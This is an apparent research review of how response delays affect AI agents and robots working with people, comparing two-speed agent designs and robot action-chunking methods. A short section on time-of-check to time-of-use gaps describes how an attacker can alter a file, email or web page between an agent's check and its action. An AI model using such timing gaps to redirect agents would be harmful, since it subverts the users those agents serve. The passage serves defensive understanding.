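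The human team was slow to respond here, probably mainly because requests had to wait in a queue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 remote assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they handle 100 a minute. If 200 requests a minute arrive for ten minutes, 1,000 cars are waiting at the end and the last one waits ten minutes, even though every assistant is working at the usual speed.

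Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that autonomous vehicles are generally programmed to stop and request help when uncertain. He saw the disruption as an "operational management failure", apparently rather than a fault in the cars' software. Stopping can be safe for one car but unsafe when many cars in a fleet do it at once. An article from Stanford CIS, a center for internet law and policy, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free particular cars first.

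Waymo responded by giving the cars more information about outages so that they could proceed "more decisively". The cars should then ask for help less often, but they will also make more decisions without a human check. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how many cars it has per remote operator, which makes it hard to judge how well the system would handle another outage. In a letter the same month, Senator Markey's office (2026) warned that policies and standards for remote assistance vary widely between companies.

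Slow responses are only part of the problem with driverless cars at emergency scenes. In July 2026, NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, called on developers to address a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders. Its letter, quoted in Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026), describes cars that drove into active scenes or failed to recognize flares, smoke and flashing lights. A quicker answer from a remote assistant wouldn't help when a car fails to detect that it needs help.

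### Checking first and acting later

An outdated action can also cause harm in software. Suppose a couple ask an agent to book a trip. It checks their shared calendar, sees that Friday is free, and spends 40 seconds comparing flights before buying a nonrefundable ticket. Meanwhile, one of them adds a hospital appointment on Friday. The agent's plan was correct when it was made, but the ticket now conflicts with the appointment.

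Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the term to language-model agents that read the state of something in one step and act on it in a later one, assuming nothing has changed. An attacker can exploit the delay by changing the file, email or web page between the two steps. In shared work, the human partner can cause the same failure by accident by continuing to work.

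The gap also exists within a single step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies agents that operate a web browser. The page can change after the agent picks a target but before its click takes effect, so the click does something the agent didn't intend. For instance, a banner might load at the top of the page and push a "Delete" button to where "Save" used to be.

Researchers have only begun to study this. *Mind the Gap* includes a set of test tasks, each labeled by hand for whether a change between two steps could make the second step wrong. The labels identify tasks that could fail but don't measure how often they do. A July 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists only two papers in this category. It reports that one found the problem common and exploitable in ten open-source browser agents and on many real websites.

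An agent that acts faster leaves less time for the calendar to change first, but an attacker who controls a web page can time its changes to fit even a short gap.

### Objections to the safety argument

Treating a late response as a safety problem makes sense only where a hazard can develop faster than the agent responds and nothing else will deal with it in time. Many shared tasks have no hard deadline. If an agent takes 30 seconds to suggest an edit to a report, its partner only loses 30 seconds. Calling every such delay a safety problem would push designers toward smaller, faster models even where better reasoning would be more useful.

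A hasty wrong action can also be worse than a late one. Uber had reason to fear false alarms, because a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of those 25 followed unnecessary braking. After Uber removed the one-second pause, it reported no increase in hard braking due to false alarms, but by then it had lowered its top testing speed from 45 mph to 25 mph.

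Deadlines can also exclude the most valuable answers. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) tested language models on simulated decisions about laboratory samples. When an answer was late, the system took a safe fallback action instead, such as rejecting the sample. Answers that matched the fallback added no value, and those that differed from it could need more reasoning time. Across 1,200 decisions, the late answers were worth about five times as much as the on-time ones.

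In an invented example, a system gives four answers. Three arrive on time and are worth 1 point each, and one arrives late and would have been worth 5. The average answer is worth 2 points and 75% are on time, so an evaluation that multiplies the two would estimate 1.5 points per decision. But only the on-time answers count, so the system earns 3 points in total, or 0.75 per decision. Barazandeh and colleagues found an error of about this size, where multiplying predicted roughly twice the value that reasoning delivered.

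This is a good reason to extend a deadline where the process allows it, but not to ignore one, because the late answers were valuable only in theory. Rejecting a sample is also an unusually safe fallback, and a car in traffic or a robot holding something heavy may have no equally safe option.

The evidence that language-model latency physically injures people is thin. Uber's car in Tempe used lidar, radar and cameras to classify objects, and its one-second pause was a design choice. In San Francisco, the cars were waiting for human staff, and SFCTA's account of the hearing mentions delays to emergency services but no resulting injuries. For language models, the evidence comes from timing tests, simulations and trials like the one by Huang and colleagues, in which models that were too slow could not finish a trip. The lack of reported injuries may be partly because engineers rarely let a slow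 model control the brakes. If so, it is weak evidence of what would happen if they did.

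## How can an agent keep acting while it thinks?

One option is a two-speed agent, which has a fast part that always acts in time and a slow part that reasons in the background. If the slow part needs ten seconds to decide what to do about the next order, the fast part can keep the agent's cook chopping in the meantime.

The idea of a two-speed agent comes from dual-process theory in psychology, which Daniel Kahneman popularized in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. The theory describes human thought as a mix of fast, automatic responses (System 1) and slower, deliberate reasoning (System 2). Engineers mostly borrow this division without claiming that software thinks like a person. *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* (2026) treats the division as a useful abstraction for building agents, and Wen and colleagues note that they have no evidence that their two-speed agent works the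 way people do.

### HLA: acting on the raw command first

The Hierarchical Language Agent (HLA), which volunteers preferred to its two slower variants, has three layers:

- **Slow Mind** (GPT-3.5) works out what the person wants. It receives each new command together with earlier commands and the state of the kitchen, and passes on a concrete intention, such as "Cook Alice Soup".
- **Fast Mind** (a compressed Llama 2 model) receives the intention, the recent moves and a list of what is currently possible. About a second later, it passes on a macro action, which is a high-level move such as "chop a tomato".
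- **Executor** (a script) turns the macro action into single steps, including finding a path across the kitchen. It produces a step in about 0.08 seconds.

Suppose a player has asked for two chopped tomatoes and then says "one more". Slow Mind needs the earlier command to work out what "one" refers to. Fast Mind receives the new command at the same moment and acts on the player's raw words until Slow Mind's interpretation arrives. The cook keeps working, and if Fast Mind starts on the wrong vegetable, it can correct this at its next decision.

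Slow Mind also checks at intervals whether the agent has done what the player asked, and writes messages to the player. Once it judges that a request is complete, it deletes the intention. Fast Mind then works from the latest chat message, which helps keep the cook's moves consistent with what the agent has told the player. Liu and colleagues tried having Slow Mind interpret commands, write messages and check progress in one call. The average time to complete a command with a quantity, such as "Chop 3 Lettuce", rose from 13 to 35 seconds, and the agent passed half of these commands instead of all of them.

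A small model often picks poor moves, so HLA corrects its choices with a formula. Leaving out a constant, the score of a macro action is

log U = log P + αV

P is the probability that Fast Mind gives to the action, and V is the action's value for the game score. The weight α is small while the player is waiting on a request and larger once the request is complete. The agent takes the action with the highest score.

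Suppose Fast Mind gives chopping a probability of 0.6 and serving a soup 0.4, and V is 0 for chopping and 1 for serving. If α is 0.2, chopping scores −0.51 and serving −0.72, so the agent chops, as the player asked. If α then rises to 1, serving scores 0.08, so the agent serves the soup instead.

The researchers set every value of V by hand and wrote the 21 macro actions and the script that carries them out. The agent depends heavily on that script. When Fast Mind had to choose single steps, each step took 0.71 seconds, the cook kept getting stuck, and the agent missed every order. Much of HLA's skill in the kitchen is therefore specific to this game, and a team would have to rewrite the fast layer to use it elsewhere. Liu and colleagues suggest replacing the script with a policy that the agent learns by trial and error.

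### MonTA: calling the slow model only when needed

HLA's large model runs throughout the game. In *Towards Real-time Adaptation of Embodied Agent in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Liu, Zhang and Huang (2026) used a large model only when the partners get in each other's way. Their agent, MonTA ("Monitor-then-Adapt"), normally follows a simple planner that takes the shortest route to the next job. A monitor checks about seven times a second whether both partners are going for the same job or their routes will collide.

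The monitor converts a description of the kitchen into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then compares this embedding with those of example situations, which GPT-4o had sorted into ones that call for a change of plan and ones that don't. This method doesn't generate any text, and it was more accurate than asking a small language model and faster than asking a large one.

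| Method of detecting conflicts | Time per check | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.42 s | 80% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.14 s | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.08 s | 53% |
| Comparison of embeddings | 0.15 s | 92% |

When the monitor finds a conflict, it calls one of two slower modules, both based on GPT-4o. One handles clashes over jobs and receives the recipe, the state of the kitchen and the jobs open to each partner. The other handles clashes of routes and receives both partners' expected paths and some alternatives with their lengths. Either module can send the agent's cook somewhere else or ask the person to do something, such as let the agent pass first. When the monitor no longer detects a conflict, the agent returns to its original plan.

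This saves a lot of computing, but the slow model only starts to think once the conflict has appeared. In tests, GPT-4o took an average of 2.1 seconds to resolve a conflict over jobs and 0.8 seconds to resolve one over routes. Two people in a narrow passage would often have resolved the conflict by then. GPT-4o's plans were also unreliable, succeeding in 68% of the test situations involving jobs and 43% of those involving routes.

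Liu, Zhang and Huang tested the complete agent with a scripted partner that never gave way. MonTA averaged 156 points in an open kitchen and 53 and 77 in two cramped ones, where the simple planner without MonTA scored nothing. The researchers ran only five games per kitchen. In a separate study, 32 volunteers rated MonTA's instructions in 20 situations and found them reasonable and consistent in nearly 75%. Some volunteers disagreed about who should move out of the way. None of them played with the agent, so the ratings don't show whether its instructions would have come soon enough to be useful.

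### Old guidance in Doom

*System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) measured how old a slow model's guidance can get in the shooting game Doom, with no human partner. A small model chose a command every half second, and software called a larger reasoning model when the small one seemed unsure or the player was stuck. The game kept running while the larger model reasoned. In the versions that held on to a plan once they had one, the typical plan was based on a view of the game that was 9 to 29 seconds old when the plan took effect.

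None of the agents reached the exit. Bailo also tried replacing the reasoning model with a fixed instruction to explore, given under the same conditions. This agent covered as much of the map as the one with the reasoning model and opened slightly more doors (9.7 per game, compared with 8.0). It also died more often (2.7 times per game, compared with 1.3), but with three games per version, that difference could be chance. Most of the gain in ground covered therefore seems to have come from sticking to a course for a while, and little from the reasoning. The reasoning kept the larger model busy for 38–70% of each game.

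Old information was only part of the problem. The reasoning model's prompt mentioned that some doors need keys, but the game didn't report which doors were locked. All 25 failed plans in the main versions ended at a closed door. In 17 of those cases, the model's reasoning treated the door as locked, and the model chose to open the door only once.

### DPT-Agent: a fast part that never stops

Zhang and colleagues built DPT-Agent for their burger kitchen, and its fast part can play the whole game by itself. This part is a finite-state machine, a program with a fixed set of situations and rules for moving from one to another. By default, it works on the order with the least time left. Language models running in the background can change its priorities, but it never has to wait for them.

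| Part | Receives | Runs | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner inference (language model) | The history of the game and its own previous note | From time to time, in the background | A short note on the partner's habits and plans |
| Reflection (language model) | The history, the latest note and its previous guidelines | From time to time, in the background | Guidelines for the agent, under 100 words |
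| Rule writer (language model) | Recent events, the note and the guidelines | At intervals, while the cook keeps working | Urgent tasks, written as code |
| State machine | The urgent tasks and the current state of the kitchen | Throughout the game | A macro action |
| Script | The macro action | Up to once every 0.25 seconds | A single step |

The rule writer can attach a condition to a task. In simplified form, one of the examples in its prompt is:

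```
if beef_cooked + beef_cooking < 3:
    prepare(beef)
```

The state machine checks the condition against the current state of the kitchen, which may have changed since the language model started writing. If the partner has put more beef on in the meantime, the agent skips the task. Each urgent task runs only once, and the state machine then returns to its normal behavior. *TypeGo* (2026), a robot system, uses conditions in a similar way. It runs four layers at once, and one of the slower layers writes pairs of conditions and responses. A faster layer watches for those conditions as it works.

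Partner inference can be useful fairly early in a game. A version of DPT-Agent based on a DeepSeek model played with a scripted partner that only prepared beef. By step 78, 19.5 seconds into the game, the agent had noted that its partner focused on beef and recommended leaving that task to the partner while it handled the lettuce, bread and assembly. Unlike a script, a person might change jobs just as the note is ready.

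### DPT-Agent with scripted partners

Zhang and colleagues compared DPT-Agent with two common ways of running a language-model agent. In ReAct, the model writes brief reasoning before choosing an action. Reflexion adds written lessons from earlier mistakes. The partners were three scripts, one that prepared beef, one that prepared lettuce and one that assembled burgers. The table shows average scores for some of the 17 models, including OpenAI's o3-mini at high reasoning effort ("o3-mini-high").

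| Model | Time per answer in DPT-Agent | ReAct | DPT-Agent without partner inference | Full DPT-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 36.0 s | −43 | 66 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | 34.6 s | 21 | 57 | 74 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9 s | 36 | 19 | 40 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.1 s | −7 | 50 | 53 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.4 s | 29 | 70 | 62 |
| Average of all 17 | 10.1 s | 12 | 44 | 47 |

The result for o3-mini-high best shows what a fast part can do. Its answers took almost as long in DPT-Agent (36 seconds) as under ReAct (39 seconds), so the 98-point difference came from what the cook did while the model was thinking. The prompts explain some of the difference. Under ReAct, the model was instructed to assign enough tasks to keep the cook busy, which it couldn't do with one answer every 39 seconds. In DPT-Agent, it was instructed that the cook would fill orders automatically and to step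 in only when something had to change. The agent's share of the work on burgers that the team served rose from zero under ReAct to 72% in DPT-Agent.

Partner inference raised the score for ten models and lowered it for seven. It lowered o3-mini-high's score by about 11 points and raised DeepSeek-R1's by about 18. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some models are not good enough at inferring a partner's intentions.

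In a solo cooking game, the state machine scored 65 without a language model, while the best language model scored 46 on its own. DPT-Agent without partner inference scored at most 60 with any of the 15 models tried, so adding a language model to the state machine lowered its score every time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that DPT-Agent has difficulty beating the state machine consistently. Two reasons they mention are the delay of large models and faulty rules from smaller ones.

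These results make it hard to say how much the slow part, the language model, contributes. A state machine written for one kitchen already includes most of what a cook has to do there, and the language model mainly changes the order of the jobs. In a task without such a program, the language model would have more to add, but the agent would have no fast part until somebody built one.

### DPT-Agent with people

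Zhang and colleagues then recruited 71 university students, 68 of whom provided valid data. Of these, 36 played on one map and 32 on another. Each student played two games of about two minutes with each of four agents, all using GPT-4o-mini, and then ranked the agents. The students were not told how the agents differed.

| | ReAct | Reflexion | DPT-Agent without partner inference | Full DPT-Agent |
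|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, map 1 | 99 | 98 | 103 | 112 |
| Average score, map 2 | 115 | 120 | 152 | 161 |
| Preference points, map 1 | 88 | 80 | 91 | 101 |
| Preference points, map 2 | 63 | 73 | 95 | 89 |

An agent got four preference points each time a student ranked it first, three for second place, two for third and one for last.

On the second map, both versions of DPT-Agent did much better than the other two agents. The gaps on the first map are small given that the averages have standard errors of 5 to 10 points. Partner inference added 8 or 9 points on each map, but on either map alone, that gain could also be due to chance.

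Players on the first map liked the full agent best, but those on the second preferred the version without partner inference, even though they scored slightly lower with it. That version did 62% of the work on the burgers, compared with 59% for the full agent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may prefer a partner who does more of the work.

All four agents in this experiment, including the ReAct and Reflexion agents, had a state machine as their fast part. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of reflecting in the background, not the benefit of having a fast part. The students also never played with the state machine alone. Given how well it did in the solo game, they might have scored just as well without a language model.

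### AgileThinker: reading unfinished reasoning

AgileThinker, the two-speed agent that Wen and colleagues tested in their three games, uses language models for both its fast and slow parts. The fast model can read the slow one's reasoning before it is finished. In DPT-Agent, the hand-written state machine receives nothing until a language model has completed its answer.

Suppose the game moves on every 8,000 tokens and the fast model may use 2,000 of them:

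1. The slow model (DeepSeek-R1) receives a snapshot of the game and starts to reason.
2. After 6,000 tokens, the fast model (DeepSeek-V3) receives the current state and everything the slow model has written so far. It has 2,000 tokens' worth of time to choose one move.
3. The game moves on. The slow model continues from the same snapshot, so when the fast model chooses its second move, it can read about 14,000 tokens of reasoning.
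4. When the slow model finishes its plan, it starts again from a new snapshot.

The slow model's reasoning is about an earlier state of the game, so the fast model's prompt gives the turn on which that reasoning started and includes an instruction to treat it as a reference, not a command. In the Snake game, this helped AgileThinker avoid the trap where both single-speed agents crashed. The fast model had the snake's current position and used the slow model's reasoning about the nearest food to steer towards food that was safer to reach.

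At medium difficulty, AgileThinker's average score fell from 0.90 at the slowest clock to 0.58 at the fastest, while the planning agent's fell almost to zero. AgileThinker also did better than the reactive agent as the games got harder. Its score fell from 0.88 on easy games to 0.50 on hard ones, where the reactive agent scored only 0.15.

Combining a fast and a slow model did not always beat using one alone, though. In Snake, the planning agent scored 0.96 at the slowest clock speed, compared with 0.83 for AgileThinker. At the fastest, the reactive agent scored 0.48 and AgileThinker 0.42. A fast model can spoil a good plan when there is plenty of time, and the slow model may not have written anything useful yet when time is very short.

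Wen and colleagues also varied how much of each 8,000-token interval the fast model could use. The best amount was about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and about 2,000 in Snake and Overcooked. With 500 tokens, the fast model ran out of time before it could use the slow model's guidance. When its share was too large, it started earlier than necessary, so it had less of the slow model's reasoning to read and was idle after choosing its move. The best amount was close to the most the fast model would use without a limit, which a designer can measure in advance for each task.

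The advantage held up in a test on a real clock, with a new update every six minutes:

| Game | Reactive agent | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Snake | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Overcooked | 0.57 | 0.89 |

Running two models at once uses more computing than running one, which could explain some of the gain. To check this, the researchers made the two models take turns, with no more tokens in total than a single model would have had. At 8,000 tokens per update, AgileThinker's score fell from 0.84 to 0.72 in Freeway and from 0.92 to 0.85 in Overcooked, but rose slightly in Snake, from 0.54 to 0.58. In Freeway and Overcooked, it still scored well above the single-speed agents, so dividing the work helps even without extra computing.

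A more practical obstacle is that the design needs a slow model whose reasoning the fast model can read. Wen and colleagues used DeepSeek models because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not provide their models' full reasoning. In a version built with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the fast model could read only the finished plan. In Freeway at 8,000 tokens per update, this version scored 0.31, compared with 0.25 for planning alone. The DeepSeek version scored 0.85 at that speed, though differences between the models may explain some of the gap.

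AgileThinker's only partner was the onion-carrying script, and the games ran far too slowly for a person to join in.

### When the two parts don't fit together

A fast model has to use guidance that it may never have seen in training. In *The Latent Bridge*, Li and Shi (2026) studied this in single-player Atari games. Their fast model acted about 15 times a second and their slow model produced guidance about once a second, so each piece of guidance covered about 15 actions. They gave the guidance to the fast model either as text added to its prompt or through a small trained network that converted the slow model's internal activity directly into input for the fast one.

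| Game | Fast model alone | With text | With the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 273 | 401 | 628 |
| RoadRunner | 0 | 475 | 608 |
| River Raid | 994 | 639 | 566 |

In two of these games, the trained network did best. But in River Raid, both kinds of guidance lowered the fast model's score, so the slow model used computing power only to make the result worse. Across all the games, the trained network helped in roughly the same places as text did. Li and Shi conclude that the benefit depends mostly on whether the task rewards slow reasoning, not on how the reasoning reaches the fast model. The RoadRunner result also overstates the benefit of guidance, because the fast model scored well without help when it was trained with a different method.

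Using both kinds of guidance at once never scored higher than using the better one alone, and in RoadRunner it cut the score by 96%. The fast model had learned to act on one kind of extra input at a time, and it chose worse actions when given both. Bailo had the opposite problem in a small pilot test in Doom, where a model trained on the game ignored written advice. The reasoning model could influence play only by overriding that model.

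An override has its own risks in shared work. If a cook is about to put a plate down for its partner and the slow part suddenly sends it to the lettuce, the partner sees it change direction for no visible reason. None of these experiments measured how often that happens or how people react.

### CoWork-X: thinking between games

A more radical option is to do all the slow thinking before the game starts. In *CoWork-X* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), two AI cooks play the burger game using only a library of rules written in Python, with no language model running during the game. Afterwards, a language model reads the logs, looks for errors and long periods of inactivity, and rewrites the library for the next game.

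In one change, the language model revised a rule to allow for a partner. The original rule treated bread as available if there was at least one piece, so both cooks would go for the last piece and one would get stuck. The revised rule required two pieces, in case the partner took one, and the score rose from 160 to 180.

Over 30 games, CoWork-X averaged 96.3 points and a version of DPT-Agent averaged 6.2. CoWork-X's average rose from 52 in the first ten games to 128 in the last ten. CoWork-X used about 22,000 tokens per game, all of them between games, while DPT-Agent used about 30,000 during play.

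However, the comparison favors CoWork-X, which could learn from one game to the next in the same kitchen, whereas DPT-Agent started afresh each time. A 500-step game would take 125 seconds at Zhang and colleagues' normal speed, but CoWork-X finished one in 2.6 seconds and a ReAct agent took 182. The game apparently ran at whatever pace the agents' software allowed. If so, slow answers did not use up DPT-Agent's game time, and its low score has some other cause.

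Rewriting the rules can also make them worse. CoWork-X reached 180 points in seven of its last ten games but scored −50 in two others after bad rewrites. Lin and colleagues keep the best earlier library so that the language model can go back to it, but the model does so only after a bad game. That is acceptable in a simulation but less so when the agent is working with a person.

Both cooks in this experiment also followed the same library, so each had a partner with the same habits, whereas a person would have different ones. If a human partner started a game by taking over the job that the rules assign to the agent, the agent could respond only in ways the library already covered, and the language model would not analyze the problem until the game was over.

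## Can an agent allow for its own delay?

A two-speed agent keeps moving while it thinks, but its slow part still plans for the world as it was when the thinking started. If the agent has a rough estimate of its delay, it can instead plan for the moment when its action will take effect.

Most research on this idea comes from robotics. The delays are usually fractions of a second. Of the robot experiments described here, only a table-tennis test has a human partner.

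### Why robots compute actions in chunks

Many robots now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction such as "fold the shirt" into motor commands. These models are too slow to compute each command separately. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) describes a model that needs 46 milliseconds just to read its input, for a robot that needs a new command every 20 milliseconds.

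The model therefore computes a short sequence of commands, called an action chunk, all at once. In Black and colleagues' experiments, a chunk had 50 commands, enough for one second. With the default method, the robot carried out 25 of them and then stopped until the next chunk arrived. These stops slow the work and make the robot move differently from the demonstrations its model learned from.

The robot can avoid stopping if the model computes the next chunk of commands while the current one is running. But the new chunk is then based on an old observation, and its first few commands are for moments that have already passed. The robot can skip those commands, but the rest may not fit what it is doing now.

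Black and colleagues illustrate this with a robot moving around an obstacle. The current chunk goes over the obstacle, but the new one, which arrives seven steps after the observation it is based on, goes under it. If the robot switches between them, it jerks from one path to the other. Averaging the two paths makes the change gentler but could lead the robot into the obstacle. When the researchers averaged paths on a real robot with an extra 100 milliseconds of delay, its arms shook enough to trigger its protective stop.

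### Real-time chunking

Black and colleagues' solution, real-time chunking (RTC), works with models that start from random noise and refine it into a chunk over several rounds. Image generators work similarly and can fill in a missing part of a picture to match the rest. RTC treats the commands the robot is about to carry out as the finished part of the picture.

Suppose a chunk has 16 commands, the robot has carried out five of them, and computing a new chunk takes four steps:

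1. The robot sends its latest observation to the model and keeps moving.
2. The program estimates the delay from the longest of its recent delays, which here is four steps.
3. It freezes the next four commands of the old chunk, because the robot will have carried them out before the new chunk is ready.
4. The model fills in the other 12 commands. The old chunk still has plans for seven of these steps, and the program pulls the new commands towards those plans, less strongly the further ahead they are.
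5. When the new chunk is ready, the robot switches to it at the fifth command, and the program records how long the computation took.

Black and colleagues' formula gives these weights for the old plan:

| Command in the new chunk | Weight of the old plan |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 (frozen) | 1 |
| 5 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.19 |
| 11 | 0.01 |
| 12 to 16 (new) | 0 |

The gradual decline matters because freezing the first few commands is often not enough to stop the new chunk from changing strategy straight afterwards.

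The researchers tested RTC on a two-armed robot in six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable. They made 480 attempts across all the methods, with as much as 200 milliseconds of added delay. As the delay grew, the robot's rate of work did not fall with RTC, but it fell steadily when the robot paused between chunks. Even not counting the pauses, the robot finished tasks sooner with RTC, which suggests that smoother motion led to fewer mistakes.

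RTC requires each chunk to be at least twice as long as the delay. A one-second chunk can therefore cover a delay of up to half a second. A language model that takes four seconds would need to plan at least eight seconds ahead. RTC also adds to the delay by raising the model's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) removes this extra time by training the model to continue from frozen commands. This version did better at longer delays in simulation, but developers have to choose the range of delays in advance.

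Neither version gives the model a newer observation. If someone moves a cup while the model is computing, the arm will move smoothly to where the cup used to be.

### VLASH: planning from the robot's future position

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VLASH*, deal with the part of the future that the robot can calculate. The robot knows its own position and which commands it will carry out before the new chunk is ready. If there are two such commands, its position at the switch will be

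s₃ = s₁ + a₁ + a₂

Here s₁ is the current position, and a₁ and a₂ are the movements still to come. If a gripper is 10 centimeters along a table and still has to move forward twice, by 2 centimeters each time, the model plans from 14 centimeters.

The model receives this future position together with the current camera image. Existing models make little use of the position, so the researchers retrained them on examples that paired the same image with several future positions and the correct commands for each. The correct commands therefore depended on the position as well as the image.

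In the table-tennis test, a person served to the robot 20 times. The robot returned 11 serves with VLASH and none with RTC, with simple switching or when it stopped between chunks. This is encouraging for work with people, but the person had no influence after the serve, when physics determined the ball's path.

VLASH doesn't predict changes in the surroundings. *EagleVLA* (2026) predicts how the robot's pending commands will change the scene, but not changes that somebody else makes.

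### Correcting each command

Another approach is to let the plan go out of date and repair it as the robot moves. Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Leave No Observation Behind*, added a small network that runs at every step. It receives the newest observation, the planned command and the command's place in the chunk, and calculates an adjustment:

command carried out = planned command + correction

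The network learns by comparing the large model's commands with those in expert demonstrations. The method is called A2C2, short for Asynchronous Action Chunk Correction.

In a simulated test with a robot arm, each chunk arrived ten steps late and the arm carried out 40 commands from it. A2C2 raised the success rate from 64.4% to 84.2%. With no delay and the arm carrying out all 50 commands in a chunk, A2C2 still raised success from 72.2% to 81.6%, since even a chunk that arrives instantly is out of date by the time the robot reaches its last command.

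This kind of correction could move the gripper towards a cup that someone has pushed aside. It probably couldn't make the robot leave that cup to the person and fetch another one, because that would need a different plan.

### PACT-VLA: choosing at the last moment

In *PACT-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the model prepares several candidate chunks from the same earlier observation. One step before the switch, the robot takes a new observation, and the program picks the candidate that fits it best.

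To score each candidate, the program adds random noise to it and uses the original model, given the new observation, to predict how to remove that noise. If the prediction leads back towards the candidate, the model would probably generate similar commands now. The program picks the candidate with the smallest mismatch. This method requires no extra training.

The table shows success rates on Kinetix, a set of simulated physics tasks such as throwing, catching and balancing.

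| Method | One-step delay | Four-step delay |
|---|---|---|
| Simple switching | 75.1% | 48.9% |
| RTC | 89.3% | 62.2% |
| RTC with training | 88.5% | 72.1% |
| PACT-VLA | 91.1% | 77.2% |
| VLASH | 88.3% | 80.4% |
| VLASH with PACT-VLA's selection | 89.4% | 85.0% |

At a four-step delay, PACT-VLA led RTC by 15.0 percentage points. VLASH did even better, but it used a model trained specifically for delay. Adding PACT-VLA's selection to VLASH and two other methods improved all three at every delay tested.

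On real robots that toasted bread, loaded a dishwasher and poured coffee beans, PACT-VLA succeeded in 82% of attempts and simple switching in 60%. When the program chose among several candidates using the old observation, it succeeded in 64.7%, so most of the gain came from the new observation rather than from having more candidates.

The benefit was smaller in LIBERO, a simulated test in which a robot arm handles objects. At a four-step delay, PACT-VLA raised one model's success rate from 60.0% to 63.5%, still far below the 94% at a one-step delay. At that shorter delay, the "new" observation is the same as the old one, and success fell slightly for both models tested.

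Preparing and scoring four candidates took up to 60.2 milliseconds in 99% of cases on one graphics card, compared with 35.4 milliseconds for a single chunk. The robot received 30 commands a second, so both times fell within two steps and the selection added no steps of delay. At 50 commands a second, the selection would have added two.

### The methods under equal conditions

Agouzoul compared four of these methods using the same base model and the same tests. The comparison does not include PACT-VLA. These are the approximate success rates on LIBERO, with the average time to compute a chunk:

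| Method | No delay | 20-step delay | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple switching | 61% | 10–12% | 405 ms |
| RTC | 75% | 20% | 470 ms |
| RTC trained for delays of up to 4 steps | 57% | 33% | 403 ms |
| VLASH trained for delays of up to 16 steps | 57–61% | 56% | – |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% | 412 ms |

RTC was best without delay but lost most of its advantage as the delay grew. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) also reports that RTC and related trained methods get much worse at high latency. A2C2 was the strongest method at delays of four steps or more. The time shown for it includes only one correction, and correcting all 50 commands in a chunk raised total computation by 75%.

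VLASH's result overstates its performance because the test gave it the robot's true future positions instead of estimates. On Kinetix, where it wasn't given these positions, training it for delays of up to 15 steps lowered its performance by nearly 10 percentage points when the delay was short. Developers therefore need to know roughly how long the delay will be, but real delays vary, and Agouzoul kept the delay constant in each test.

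Whether a method appears to help can also depend on the test. RoboTwin, a standard robot simulation, pauses the simulated world while the model computes, so *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) had to modify it to make latency affect the results. *RAVEL* (2026) used tasks with moving objects and found that several existing methods did no better than the baseline, although more recent camera input did help.

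### What changes when the partner is a person

Knowing its own pending commands doesn't help a robot predict what a person will do next. Until the model has processed an image of the person's movement, the robot can respond to that movement only by guessing it in advance.

Smooth motion can hide how slow that response is. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, calculated the average time between a sudden event and the robot's first response to it:

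- **Stopping between chunks:** 1.5L + 0.5D
- **Computing while moving:** L + 0.5D

L is the time needed to compute a chunk, and D is the time the robot spends carrying out commands before it requests another. Computing while moving therefore shortens the average delay by only half of L. On a small consumer graphics card, one model's average delay fell from 622 to 470 milliseconds. Lu and colleagues reduced it to 372 milliseconds by having the model finish the first command early and send it while computing the rest.

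This helps to explain a much larger figure for VLASH, which cut the longest reaction time on one graphics card from 546 to 46 milliseconds. Without VLASH, the robot carried out half a second of commands before it looked again, while with VLASH it looked again as soon as each computation finished. Most of the improvement came from looking more often rather than from predicting the robot's position.

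If a language-model agent's cook stands still during a four-second delay, predicting its own position is of little use. The prediction would be more useful in a two-speed agent, where the slow part could plan from the position the fast part is about to reach. In both cases, the main uncertainty is whether the person will have taken the soup by the end of the delay.

### BayesBeliefAgent: interrupting a plan when the partner changes course

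An agent can't calculate a person's next move, but it can notice when the person stops doing what it expected. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, built BayesBeliefAgent to do this in Overcooked. A language model chooses the agent's next job. Meanwhile, a simpler program estimates which job the partner is doing, using Bayes' rule:

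new belief in a job ∝ old belief × P(move 1 given the job) × P(move 2 given the job) × …

The agent doesn't know how its partner chooses moves, so it uses the probability that it would make the same moves itself.

Suppose the agent is 90% sure its partner is chopping and gives plating a 10% chance. The partner then takes two steps towards the plates. Each step has a probability of 0.1 if the partner is chopping and 0.6 if plating. Multiplying gives 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 for chopping and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 for plating, so the agent is now 80% sure the partner is plating.

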